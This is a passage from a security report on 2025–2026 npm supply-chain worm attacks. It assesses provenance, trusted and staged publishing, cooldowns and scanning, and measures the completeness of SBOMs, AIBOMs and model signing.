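The smallest figures, from Aikido's *Keyv and friends compromised in npm supply chain attack* and Chainguard's *The keyv and cacheable npm Supply Chain Attack*, cover only the packages at the centre of the attack. Chainguard found that other trackers' totals ranged from about 400 to more than 2,200. The StepSecurity figures, which come from a Russian news report, *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), explain this range. The low totals count packages, and the high ones count releases, with about five per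 package. The StepSecurity figures also fit the package count in Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again*. VentureBeat's reference to thousands of affected packages probably counts releases as packages. The release count in *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026), from the government agency CSA Singapore, may be lower because it was made earlier or by a different method.

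These totals don't show how many malicious releases had valid provenance. According to Elastic Security Labs, the worm spread beyond keyv by using stolen npm credentials. Many of the later releases may therefore have had no provenance.

SLSA suggests that users could defend against such attacks by demanding evidence about the source as well as the build, for example that a second trusted person had approved each change. That would have exposed the keyv commit if a second person had normally approved the project's changes. But many small libraries have only one maintainer, so they have no second person to approve changes.

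### A comment that started a release

Later in August, an attacker obtained valid provenance without taking over an account or altering a cache. The target was OpenAPI React Query Codegen, an npm package that generates code for calling web services. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026) puts the package's downloads at 671,000 a month.

The project's release workflow let maintainers build a pull request's code and publish it as a trial version by leaving a two-word comment on the pull request. Sharma (2026), in *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow*, found that the workflow never checked who had written the comment. On August 28, a stranger opened a pull request and left the comment to trigger the workflow.

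Ten malicious versions reached npm between 20:00 and 20:21 UTC. Two were trial versions, and the other eight looked like ordinary updates to four generations of the package, so they could reach users who had stayed on an older generation. According to the maintainer's repair note, quoted by SafeDep, code from the pull request ran in a job with permission to request identity tokens, so it could publish any version.

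A researcher posted a public warning at 20:18:44, and the attacker began a second batch 45 seconds later. Kennedy (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud worm hits openapi-react-query-codegen*, reports that the account behind the pull request then replied to the warning, claiming the package seemed fine and telling people to stop spreading misinformation. The malicious versions remained available until about 23:11.

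Wiz (2026) counts eight malicious versions instead of ten, presumably because it leaves out the two trial versions. Two of the eight had no install script, but the attacker had given them a less obvious trigger. Sharma installed both on isolated machines and saw them download the same program as the others. Kennedy mistakenly describes both as clean because of the missing install script.

All ten versions had valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The alarm that SLSA proposed after the TanStack attack might not have helped, because these runs did reach their publishing steps, according to Sharma. Package size was again a clue. SafeDep measured the last clean version at 232 kilobytes and a malicious one at 6.4 megabytes.

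The provenance may also have contained a clue. The project's genuine releases started when a maintainer added a version tag to the source. A comment doesn't create such a tag, so a tool that required one in the attestation could have rejected all ten versions. Under SLSA, users are meant to compare provenance with expected values in this way, but the check works only if somebody has configured the tool to match the project's normal release process.

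These attacks give a better test of SLSA's claim about Level 3 than TanStack's case alone:

| Attack | How malicious code got into the pipeline | Would Build Level 3 have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack, May | Another run left it in a shared cache | Yes |
| Red Hat, June | An employee's stolen account added it to the source | No |
| keyv, August | The maintainer's stolen account added it to the source | No |
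| OpenAPI React Query Codegen, August | The workflow built a stranger's pull request | Only in part |

In the last case, a build service that kept its signing identity out of reach could have prevented the eight imitation updates from getting valid provenance. It would still have built and signed the trial versions, because the workflow was written to publish whatever the pull request contained.

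Such attacks continued into the autumn. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in September the security company CloudSEK linked a campaign to another compromised npm package with valid provenance. The Hacker News reported that an npm package from Tensorlake was infected in October.

It is unclear whether one group carried out all these attacks. Benamou (2026), in *Shai-Hulud Trinitite Hits @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen*, identifies the August 28 malware as from the same family as the May worm, but with new encryption keys. It appeared about a day after the people Benamou describes as being behind TeamPCP were arrested in Australia. Someone may have used access the group left behind, or a different attacker may have taken over its tools.

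### Cleaning up without reinfection

Deleting the malicious package may not remove the worm. Kurmi found that the May version installed itself in the settings of Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and VS Code (a code editor), and among the services a computer starts automatically, so it could survive a restart.

The August versions also spread through victims' own source code. Kennedy found that the worm added altered settings files for coding tools to the repositories it could reach. When a colleague opened one of these projects, the tool would read the settings and run the malware again. A company that had cleaned every infected laptop could therefore be reinfected from its own repository, and the worm would then steal any newly issued credentials.

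An SBOM for the company's products would probably not reveal these files, because they configure a developer's tools and are not components of the finished software. Provenance would be no more useful, because if the worm used the new credentials to put malicious code into a release, the attestation would again contain the right repository and workflow.

The order of the clean-up also matters. VentureBeat reports that Wiz analysed the May worm and found that it deleted the user's files if the victim followed the usual advice and revoked the stolen credentials immediately, before isolating the machine. Cycode gives a similar warning about the August version and tells victims to disable the destructive program and anything that could restart the worm before replacing any credentials.

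Build caches need as much attention as laptops. TanStack deleted every cache entry in all its GitHub repositories because its next release might otherwise have loaded the altered files again and published a third set of malicious versions with valid attestations.

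## Controls adopted by registries, build services and users after Shai-Hulud

The TanStack attacker relied on a workflow that ran a stranger's code, a cache that the release pipeline shared, an identity token that could publish without anyone's approval, and users whose machines ran new packages immediately. By the end of July 2026, developers could get some protection at each of these points. The main controls, in the order in which an attacker would meet them, are these:

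| Stage | Control | Arrived | On by default? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Refusing outsiders' code in risky workflows | June 2026 | Yes | Some projects must rewrite workflows |
| Entry | Limits on who can start workflows | June 2026 | No | Somebody must write the rules |
| Entry | 72-hour hold on recovered npm accounts | June 2026 | Yes | Locked-out maintainers can't publish |
| Spread | Read-only cache for untrusted runs | June 2026 | Yes | Possibly slower test runs |
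| Publishing | Shorter-lived npm tokens | October 2025 | Yes | Frequent replacement |
| Publishing | Trusted publishing on npm | July 2025 | No | Works with only a few build services |
| Publishing | Staged publishing | May 2026 | No | A person must approve each release |
| Publishing | Malware scan before release | July 2026 | Yes | A delay of 5 to 15 minutes |
| Installation | Block on install scripts in npm 12 | July 2026 | Yes, after upgrading | Some packages break until approved |
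| Installation | Cooldown in pnpm (24 hours) | April 2026 | Yes | Later updates |
| Installation | Cooldown in Dependabot (3 days) | July 2026 | Yes | Later updates |

GitHub (2026) described most of its own changes in a single post at the end of July.

### Entering a pipeline and spreading inside it

Workflows usually fetch source code with a standard GitHub component called `actions/checkout`. Since June 2026 the component has, by default, blocked attempts to fetch a fork's code in privileged workflows like those attackers exploited at PostHog and TanStack. GitHub made the same change to older versions of the component, so it also protects projects whose maintainers never update their workflow files. Maintainers who need the old behaviour can switch the protection off.

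Owners can now also decide who may start workflows and which events may trigger them. This could have stopped strangers from starting TanStack's size workflow, but only if somebody had known the workflow was dangerous and written a rule for it.

npm has a further check at the registry. It refuses to let a pipeline publish with an identity token if one of the riskier pull-request triggers started the run. In October it began to refuse tokens from runs that a comment had started, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). That was five weeks after a stranger's comment led to ten malicious releases of OpenAPI React Query Codegen.

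An attacker who has taken over a maintainer's npm account can publish malicious packages without compromising the build pipeline. npm now makes a high-impact account read-only for 72 hours after someone changes its email address or signs in with a recovery code, the backup for a lost second factor. GitHub's *npm extends recovery-code security holds to all accounts* (2026) announced the recovery-code rule for all accounts in September. A maintainer who really has lost their phone can't release an urgent fix for three days. The hold doesn't help if the attacker controls a computer where the maintainer is already logged in.

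The new cache rule limits how far hostile code can spread once it gets into a workflow. Runs with less trusted triggers can no longer alter the cache that other workflows use, which closes the route from TanStack's size workflow to its release pipeline. The rule does not meet SLSA's isolation requirement for Build Level 3, because trusted runs can still write to a cache that later runs will load. GitHub is also testing a firewall for builds, but so far it only records outgoing connections, so it could help detect a worm sending credentials out but could not block it.

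### Shorter-lived tokens

In September 2025, GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) promised to limit developers to three ways of publishing: from their own computers with a second factor, with tokens that last seven days, or by trusted publishing. The rules that followed were looser. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) made seven days the default for new tokens but allowed up to 90. In November, GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) required a second factor for new publishing tokens but added an option to bypass it for automated pipelines, which can't tap a security key. GitHub revoked the older "classic" tokens in December, as planned.

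These compromises were a response to maintainers' concerns. *Package Maintainers Call for Improvements to GitHub's New npm Security Plan* (Gooding, 2025) reported that maintainers supported the plan but worried about their automated workflows, support for large organisations and managing tokens. A team with hundreds of packages would have had to replace its tokens every week.

Until the end of July 2026, a thief with an npm token that bypassed two-factor authentication could use it to create more tokens or add a maintainer, so the stolen token's expiry date hardly mattered. GitHub then removed those powers but still let bypass tokens publish packages (*Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens*, 2026). It plans to end direct publishing in January 2027, after which these tokens will only be able to read private packages and queue releases for approval.

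The worm that began with keyv on August 4 arrived between those two dates. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, an analysis for StepSecurity, found that 11 of the 444 infected packages were published through their projects' own trusted-publishing workflows. The worm published the other 433 with stolen credentials. It spread in less than four hours, so even a seven-day token would usually still have been valid. If most of the stolen credentials were bypass tokens, the January rule would have kept most of the infected packages off the registry, though not keyv.

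### Trusted publishing

To set up trusted publishing, a maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow file may publish a package. When the workflow runs, npm checks the workflow's identity token and exchanges it for a publishing credential that expires within minutes, so the maintainer doesn't need to store a publishing token. GitHub adds that when a project that normally uses trusted publishing suddenly stops, as with the malicious axios release, people take the change as a sign of an attack.

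Many projects can't use it. Robert (2026) notes that it works only with the large build services, so maintainers who publish from elsewhere still need tokens. Robert also notes that it makes many packages depend on the security of a few providers. GitHub has made it somewhat easier to adopt by supporting the build service CircleCI and adding a way to set up many packages at once.

TanStack's maintainers raised a more serious objection after the attack. Once they had told npm to trust a workflow, any code that ran in it could publish, and nobody had to review the release. The September campaign called GHAPPIER exploited the same property without using a cache. According to Mascellino, the attacker could already add code to the main branch of a small project, an MCP server, which lets AI assistants use outside tools. They changed three lines so that any addition to the branch would start the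 release workflow, and 14 minutes later rewrote the workflow to publish without supervision. Anyone who could change the source could then publish the package. CloudSEK, which investigated the attack, recommends an alert on changes to the events that start a release workflow, which in this case would have gone off 14 minutes before the workflow could publish.

Unit 42 found code in the August worm that would wait until it was running in one particular project's release workflow, then use the workflow's identity to publish an infected package and sign genuine provenance for it. Unit 42 never saw the code run.

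npm's own implementation also had a flaw. It recorded the trusted repository by name and ignored the permanent number that GitHub gives each repository, at least until the project's first release from it. Suppose the twelve-person company had set up trusted publishing and then renamed its GitHub account before using it. A stranger could have registered the old name, added a workflow file with the right filename, and published the company's client package. The release would have had valid provenance with the repository name that npm expected.

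*npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company Bloom Security found more than 1,500 packages exposed in this way, with over a million combined monthly downloads. Bloom tested the attack only on its own packages, and nobody knows whether criminals had used it. GitHub received the report on June 6 and announced a fix on October 2. A new trusted-publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the project publishes with it, and the first release ties it to the repository's permanent ID.

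### Staged publishing

Staged publishing answers the TanStack maintainers' objection by separating the upload from the release. It became generally available on May 22, 2026, eleven days after the attack on them. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends combining it with trusted publishing. For the company's client package, the process would be:

1. A maintainer changes the trusted-publishing arrangement on npm to "stage-only".
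2. The pipeline builds version 2.4.0 and uploads the archive to a queue, using its identity token.
3. The maintainers see the new version in the queue and can download it to inspect its contents.
4. One of them approves it with a second factor, and npm lets users install it.

The first step is essential but easy to overlook. If the arrangement still allows direct publishing, malicious code in the pipeline can bypass the queue and publish as before.

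With stage-only publishing, the TanStack attacker could have used the stolen identity token only to submit versions for approval. The maintainers would have found 84 versions waiting, two for each package, after two failed runs. The keyv attacker would have needed the maintainer's second factor for npm as well as access to GitHub. It isn't clear how much harder this would have made the attack, because nobody has confirmed how that attacker got in.

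Staged publishing is weaker when the maintainers expect a release. In the earlier example, a malicious test library added one line to version 2.4.0 during the build. The maintainer who started that release would see the right package name and version number in the queue and have no particular reason to hesitate. The keyv attack could have passed the same way. The last keyv release had been a trial version of 6.0.0, so a request to approve 6.0.0 might have looked like the next step.

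An approver who opened the keyv archive would have had a good chance of catching the malicious release. Likhith compared it with the trial version and found only two new files, one of them 727,680 bytes of scrambled code, and a few changed lines in the package's description file. The single line added to the client package would be much harder to spot, because the maintainer would have to know what the archive should have contained.

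npm doesn't require anyone to look. The instructions in npm's *Staged publishing* tell maintainers to inspect the contents "as needed". They also describe a new batch feature with which a maintainer can approve up to 100 packages with one second-factor check. Large projects such as TanStack need something like this, but it makes careful inspection less likely. Nor does npm require a second person. GitHub confirms that any maintainer with the right to publish a package can approve its staged versions, so in a small project the person who started the release will often approve it too.

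Projects that don't want these controls can continue as before. The January 2027 restriction applies to bypass tokens, so a trusted workflow will still be able to publish directly unless its owner chooses stage-only.

### Scanning new releases

Since late July, npm has scanned packages for malware before users can install them. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) says npm may then publish a package, hold it for human review, or block it. Most maintainers don't have to do anything, and this is the only control in this section that examines the artifact itself on every release.

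The volume of releases limits how strict npm's scanning can be. npm receives over 30,000 packages a day, of which hundreds are malicious. GitHub calculates that wrongly flagging 1% would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases daily. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomed scanning before publication but pointed out that GitHub's existing scanner left hundreds of malicious packages available each day. Running the same scanner earlier would not catch malware it fails to recognise.

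The keyv worm began to spread a week after the announcement. In September the scanner missed a worm that was easier to detect. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Aikido found four new packages containing a worm from May, with the same hash. Researchers had published that hash months earlier, so the scanner could have recognised the file without analysing what the code did. In 2025 GitHub had blocked uploads containing known traces of the first Shai-Hulud worm, so it evidently had some way of doing this.

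### Install scripts and cooldowns

When npm 12 skips an install script that the user hasn't approved, it prints a warning and finishes the installation. *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026) explains that it also blocks the automatic compilation that npm used to run when a package contained a certain build file. Attackers had begun to use this compilation step to avoid scanners that looked only for install scripts.

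npm 12 also refuses dependencies that come from a Git repository or a web address instead of the registry. The malicious TanStack versions loaded their extra dependency from a commit on GitHub, so the new default would have kept it out.

Blocking install scripts causes problems for packages that need to compile something, including widely used ones for handling images and passwords. If the hospital's developers overlook the warning, the booking system will install normally and then fail when it tries to load a component that npm never built. They can approve the scripts they need, but npm's approval tool shows only the command that each script starts, not which files it reads or where it sends data. A team might therefore approve everything on the list to get its software working again. pnpm, another install program for npm packages, had blocked install scripts since January 2025.

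Attackers can avoid a block on install scripts by having their code start when somebody runs the package. The malicious code in GHAPPIER started when the user launched the MCP server. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes another September case, in a package with millions of recorded downloads. The block still helps, because a build service may install hundreds of packages it never runs, but it makes little difference to a hospital that installs a package to use it.

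A cooldown works against both kinds of malware because the user never downloads the new release. Since April 2026, pnpm has ignored versions less than 24 hours old by default. npm has offered a similar delay since February, but it is off by default. Dependabot waits three days before proposing ordinary updates but proposes security fixes immediately. Its cooldown applies only to its own proposals, so it doesn't protect a developer who installs the newest version by hand.

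A one-day cooldown would have been enough in the axios attack and in two later ones. The bad release of keyv was the latest version for about an hour and forty minutes, and the GHAPPIER release for 36 minutes. Cooldowns depend on someone finding the malware during the wait. Security companies do much of this work by scanning new releases as they appear, and StepSecurity's system flagged the August releases within minutes. Malware that stays hidden longer than the cooldown, as the SolarWinds backdoor did, will get through.

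### OpenAI's partial rollout

After the axios attack reached OpenAI's signing workflow, the company sped up work on three measures: better protection for the credentials in its pipelines, a cooldown setting for its package managers, and software to check the provenance of new packages. OpenAI was still phasing these in when the TanStack attack came six weeks later, and the two devices the malware reached didn't yet have the new settings.

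OpenAI says those settings would have prevented the download, which is plausible because outsiders reported the attack quickly enough for even a one-day waiting period to work. OpenAI doesn't say how long its waiting period was or how many devices already had it. The number of devices may not matter much, because the malware needed only one unprotected device with access to source code.

The provenance check would probably not have caught this package, because the malicious TanStack versions had valid provenance with all the expected values. A tool that also rejected packages from failed runs could have caught it, but OpenAI doesn't say that its tool did this. Requiring Build Level 3 would have blocked TanStack's genuine releases too.

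The check would have been far more useful against an attack like the one on axios, which bypassed the project's pipeline. A cooldown gives some protection even when the pipeline itself has published the malware. OpenAI was therefore right to adopt both.

### Have attacks become less common?

GitHub's July post gives dates and explanations for its changes, but no figures on how many projects use the optional ones or how many attacks any of them stopped. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) notes that many of the changes alter defaults instead of adding options. This is encouraging, because a new default on GitHub's own servers reaches every project at once. The block on install scripts, however, reaches only people who upgrade to npm 12. When npm 12 came out in July, npm's developers still hoped to include it in two current versions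 of Node.js, the program that most npm users already have.

The keyv worm suggests that many users had not upgraded to npm 12 within the first month. It found enough credentials to spread widely even though it started from an install script, which npm 12 would have skipped by default.

The successive waves have not clearly shrunk either. Researchers counted more than 500 infected packages in September 2025, 796 in November and 444 in August 2026. These counts are a poor measure of the controls, because the size of a wave depends heavily on whose credentials the worm finds first. One company's stolen credentials accounted for 141 of the August packages.

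The attack methods offer slightly better evidence. No published account of the keyv, OpenAPI React Query Codegen or GHAPPIER attacks describes a poisoned cache like the one at TanStack. The keyv and GHAPPIER attackers instead used a maintainer's access to change the source, which the June changes to workflows and caches were not meant to prevent. This is consistent with attackers switching methods after GitHub blocked cache poisoning. But three attacks are very few, and the Red Hat attacker had already used a stolen account on June 1, so attackers may have preferred the easier method all along.

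GitHub could provide much better evidence by publishing figures from its own records on how many releases npm refuses because of a risky trigger, how many staged versions maintainers reject as malicious, and how much malware the scanner blocks compared with how much others find later.

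## Measurements of how much evidence exists and whether users can act on it

GitHub has published no figures on how well its new controls work, so the best measurements come from researchers using public records. Santos-Grueiro tested a rule that refuses a release when its evidence is weaker than that of earlier releases. Users of axios could have applied this rule in March 2026.

### pnpm's rule against weaker evidence

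The package manager pnpm has offered this rule since November 2025 as an optional setting called `no-downgrade`. In pnpm 10, a release ranks highest if it came through trusted publishing, lower if it only has provenance, and lowest if it has neither. pnpm refuses any release that ranks below the best release of the same package published before it, whatever their version numbers. One refusal stops the whole installation, even if the package was only pulled in as a dependency.

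The rule also blocks legitimate releases. On September 27, 2026, Santos-Grueiro turned it on and tried to install the latest versions of the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages and of 997 others chosen at random from recently updated packages. The rule blocked 1.6% of the popular packages and 7.6% of the recently updated ones. In 83 of these 92 failures, the blocked release was a dependency, and 34 releases caused all of them. The 7.6% figure is rough, since a second random sample a week later gave 9.2%.

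A project can also trigger the rule by improving its security. Since version 11.5, pnpm has ranked staged publishing above trusted publishing, so once a project stages one release, pnpm will refuse any later release that isn't staged.

### A security fix that looks like an attack

One release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. semver is a small library for comparing version numbers, with about a billion downloads a week. In June 2023 its maintainers fixed a vulnerability in version 7.5.2 and published that version with provenance. Many projects still used 6.x, so in July a maintainer applied the same fix there (a backport) and published 6.3.1 by hand, without provenance. Because pnpm orders releases by publication date, it compares 6.3.1 with the 7.x releases and warns of a "possible package takeover" because 6.3.1 has weaker evidence.

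The axios attacker also published on an older line, and the records look much the same:

| | semver 6.3.1 | axios 0.30.4 |
|---|---|---|
| What it was | A security fix | Malware |
| Who published it | A maintainer, by hand | An attacker, from a maintainer's account |
| Provenance | None | None |
| Best earlier evidence on a newer line | Provenance | Trusted publishing |
| pnpm's decision | Refuse | Refuse |

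In 2025 a pnpm user asked for a rule that compared releases only within the same major version, which would have let the semver fix through. A pnpm maintainer objected that an attacker with a stolen token can publish on any release line, and the axios attack supported that objection. The attacker's version 0.30.4 came from the same account as the genuine 0.30.3, and neither had provenance, so a rule that checked only the 0.30 line would have accepted 0.30.4. npm's records did show a new email address for the account, but the attacker could have kept the old one.

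Many users deal with the problem by making exceptions. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories with the rule turned on. Of these, 994 exempted semver 6.3.1 by its exact version, which is reasonable because someone can inspect that one release. But 290 repositories exempted whole packages, which would also let in a malicious release.

Users can instead exempt releases older than a set age. With an age limit of a day to a year, none of the popular packages failed to install. However, 157 repositories combined an age limit with a cooldown that was at least as long. The cooldown held back every release young enough for the rule to check, so the rule affected only packages that the cooldown exempted.

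Maintainers can avoid the problem by sending backports through their usual pipeline. In April 2026 the uuid project released fixes for a vulnerability on three older release lines on the same day, publishing one manually and two through trusted publishing. pnpm refused only the manual release, and five days later the project republished that fix through trusted publishing.

### Twelve attacks replayed

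Santos-Grueiro tested which of 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 the rule could detect. In these attacks, ten on npm and two on PyPI, attackers used stolen credentials to publish a total of 41 malicious releases. Because the registries had removed the releases, Santos-Grueiro reconstructed their records from security advisories and victims' reports, then put them back into each package's history before applying the rule.

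The rule flagged 17 of the 41 releases, from five of the attacks. In the other seven attacks, no earlier release had any evidence, so the malicious releases could not have had less. These seven include the attacks on LiteLLM and on PostHog's `posthog-node` package, so users of those packages could not have noticed that provenance had gone missing.

Attackers could have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the rule by adding evidence. Thirteen followed releases that had provenance but no trusted publisher. pnpm checks whether provenance exists but not which repository it names, so an attacker could have built the package in their own repository and attached genuine provenance from there. The other two were the axios releases, where the attacker controlled the account and could have registered a new trusted publisher.

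A stricter tool could raise an alarm whenever the identity in the signing certificate changes, much as SLSA suggests for users who have no published values to compare. Santos-Grueiro tried this on 165 packages from npm and PyPI with at least two signed releases, and it raised alarms for 125, mainly because the certificate includes the branch or tag and many projects create a new tag for each release. Ignoring branches and tags cut the number to 23, but would also hide a release from an unexpected branch. Accepting any tag but still checking branches would have raised alarms for 50.

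Twelve attacks are a small sample, so the study also covered every npm malware advisory in GitHub's database from April 2023 to September 2026. Those advisories included 1,654 established packages that attackers had compromised, and 289 of them (17.5%) had earlier evidence for the rule to use. This percentage is very uncertain because one worm can infect dozens of related packages. Two waves of attacks account for about half of the 289, and the share falls to 9.3% without them. The rule would have flagged at most 12% of the malicious versions.

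The study excludes attackers who control a project's pipeline, so its results are not evidence that the rule works against attacks like those on TanStack and keyv. The advisories included 119 malicious versions released through the projects' own trusted publishers, and the rule flagged none of them. As more projects adopt trusted publishing, the rule will have more evidence to compare, but attackers will have more reason to attack pipelines.

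### How much a cooldown adds

The same 41 releases allow a rough comparison of several controls:

| Control | Malicious releases stopped, of 41 | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Strict seven-day cooldown | 40 | Malware that stays up for more than a week |
| Strict one-day cooldown | 36 | Malware that stays up for more than a day |
| Registry refuses uploads with tokens | 20 | Uploads from a stolen account |
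| `no-downgrade` | 17 | Attacks on packages without earlier evidence |

Cooldowns worked well because the malicious releases stayed online for a median of only 3.1 hours. The removal time is unknown for the one release that a seven-day cooldown might have missed.

`no-downgrade` flagged all five releases that a one-day cooldown would have missed, so the two together would have stopped all 41. This is weaker evidence for the combination than it seems, because the five releases belong to eslint-config-prettier and @rspack/core, the only two packages for which Santos-Grueiro had to infer that the malicious versions lacked provenance.

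Cooldowns appear less effective in the larger set of advisories. GitHub published an advisory within a day for 76% of the malicious versions and within a week for 83%. Advisories often appear after the registry has removed a package, so the real effect of cooldowns may be larger. Neither set includes undiscovered attacks.

These figures are also based on a strict cooldown, but pnpm's default is not strict. If no suitable version is old enough, pnpm installs a newer one. In recent pnpm releases, the cooldown is strict if the user sets the waiting period explicitly.

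### What 30 projects' releases contained

A project can use attestation tools without giving users anything to check. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) compared the workflows of 30 public GitHub projects with the evidence on their release pages. Half the projects were documented users of attestation or SLSA tools, and the others were popular projects with frequent releases.

All 15 projects that used attestations had workflows designed to tie a checked build to a hash. Seven had only source code on their GitHub release pages, so users had no built file there whose attestation they could look up. Those projects publish their built files on package registries, which the study didn't examine. An eighth project also could not be graded. Of the remaining seven, five had hashes and attestations for their release files, and two had hashes but no discoverable attestation.

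The result is five out of seven, or five out of 15 if one counts the projects that the study couldn't check. Both samples are very small. Language models graded the projects in two separate passes that agreed on only 19 of the 30, and Azarang changed one rule afterwards. Both passes still picked out the same five successful projects.

Azarang also read the documentation of 47 platforms. None of the 20 build services produced provenance by default, though six offered it as an option. Of 27 platforms for running models and AI agents, 11 recorded some form of provenance by default, but several identified files by storage address instead of hash, so a file could change while its record stayed the same. No platform's standard record included a single hash covering a model together with its instructions, tools and settings. If the hospital ran its model on one of these platforms, it might be able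 to show which version it used, but it would have to trust the platform that nothing behind the version number had changed.

### How far SBOM tools disagree

Several large studies support the earlier research that Radanliev and colleagues reviewed, which found that different tools produce different SBOMs for the same software. Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, ran four popular tools on 10,000 GitHub repositories. For 600 of these they also built a reference list, using each language's own installation tools or lockfiles, and measured what share of the components each SBOM tool found:

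| Tool | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 57.3% | 38.2% | 86.7% |
| Microsoft | 66.4% | 98.4% | 80.3% |
| Trivy | 32.3% | 54.9% | 26.5% |
| Syft | 34.1% | 36.9% | 40.0% |

The tools also listed components that were not in the reference. On average, fewer than half of the entries in even the best tool's Python lists were correct.

*Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) explains much of the difference for JavaScript. The study tested Syft, Trivy and a third tool, cdxgen, on 2,050 JavaScript projects and 1,276 Rust projects. In the JavaScript projects, Syft found 44% of the packages in the lockfiles, Trivy 33% and cdxgen 99%. Syft and Trivy scored low mainly because they often leave out packages that developers use only for building and testing. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages needed to run the software and none of the 4,930 needed only for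 development.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the list is for. The hospital would want the shorter list to check its booking system for vulnerable components, while the company that builds the client package would want the longer one because it includes the test library an attacker could use to enter the build. Prado and colleagues recommend labelling each component with its role, so that users can filter one complete list.

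Other gaps are harder to defend. When a project has no lockfile, Syft and Trivy produce an SBOM with no components. If the hospital searched that SBOM for a compromised package, it would find nothing and might conclude that it was safe. For JavaScript, cdxgen recorded hashes for 98% of components but Syft and Trivy recorded none, so users can't detect an altered package from their SBOMs. None of the three tools filled in the supplier, which has been a minimum element since 2021.

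Missing version numbers in an SBOM cause false alarms. Bhuiyan and colleagues looked up setuptools, a common Python package, in a public vulnerability database. A search for version 77.0.3 returned two vulnerabilities, but a search without a version returned six, and the user would have to work out which ones applied. In 62% of the cases where GitHub's Python SBOMs lacked a version, the developers had listed the package without specifying its version.

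Newer tools have not solved the problem. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six tools on 3,287 repositories in October 2024 and again with new versions a year later. In the first round, average agreement between tools on which packages a project contained ranged from 7.84% to 12.77%, depending on the programming language. The second round showed the same kinds of gaps, and a tool's results often differed from those of its earlier version.

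All three studies worked from source code and looked for ordinary errors. None tested whether an SBOM would expose a malicious component planted in a build. Disagreement between tools could still help an attacker. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a review of earlier research, describes a study which found that attackers could manipulate an SBOM by exploiting the way tools read package files.

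### How complete AIBOMs are

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an OWASP tool to generate AIBOMs for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The tool reads a model's card and metadata, writes a CycloneDX file and scores its completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.31 and the highest was 68.7.

Even these scores are generous. Twenty points are for basic format fields that every generated file contains, and no model scored below 46.6. The tool also gives credit for a field without judging what is in it. Almost every AIBOM had a description, but only 211 had one that was more than placeholder text. Individual fields show more than the total does:

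| Field | Share of AIBOMs that contain it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Meaningful description | 0.22% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Information about training | 0% |

The zeros are probably due more to the tool than to the models' publishers. At least some of the almost 98,000 models very likely came with a description of their purpose, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear. A supplier that wrote its own AIBOM could produce a more complete one. But none of the fields in the study's results is a hash of the weights, so an AIBOM could score well without identifying the file it describes.

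Documentation is much less complete when the count includes models that hardly anyone downloads. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the metadata of 1,922,385 Hugging Face models and found that 7.1% declared a training dataset and 29.6% declared a base model. A model without a declared base model may have been trained from scratch, or its publisher may have left the field empty. Users can't tell which from the metadata, and this matters if a popular base model turns out to contain a backdoor.

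### How many models are signed

No count of signed models appears to exist for 2025 or 2026. The nearest figure comes from *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), which found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21%. A signed commit shows who changed the repository, while OpenSSF's newer format signs the model's files themselves. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) also used commit signatures to measure signing on Hugging Face.

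Some model catalogues do sign files. NVIDIA says it has built OpenSSF signing into the publishing process for all models hosted in its NGC catalogue, although *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) describes the signing more narrowly, as applying to models NVIDIA publishes there. OpenSSF has worked with Google's Kaggle platform on a prototype that signs models automatically as developers upload them. Automatic signing would make signatures far more common, but such a system would presumably also sign a malicious model uploaded from a stolen account.

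Even if the original developers signed everything, many users would download files that those signatures don't cover. The models with the highest AIBOM scores in the study by Erfan and colleagues included many compressed or redistributed versions of well-known models such as Llama and Gemma. Compressing a model changes its files, so the original signature no longer matches, and whoever compressed it would have to sign the new files.

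Signatures on source code are uncommon too. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found valid signatures on 9.65% of 399,520 commits, a sample that excluded commits made by bots or through GitHub's website. In the machine-learning projects it studied, 82 of 1,723 contributors had any commits with a valid signature.

### Evidence that nobody checks

All these counts measure how much evidence exists, but users can ignore even complete and correct evidence. The 4,516 repositories that enabled pnpm's rule show that some developers act on provenance, but that number excludes private repositories and doesn't show what share of pnpm's users enabled the rule.

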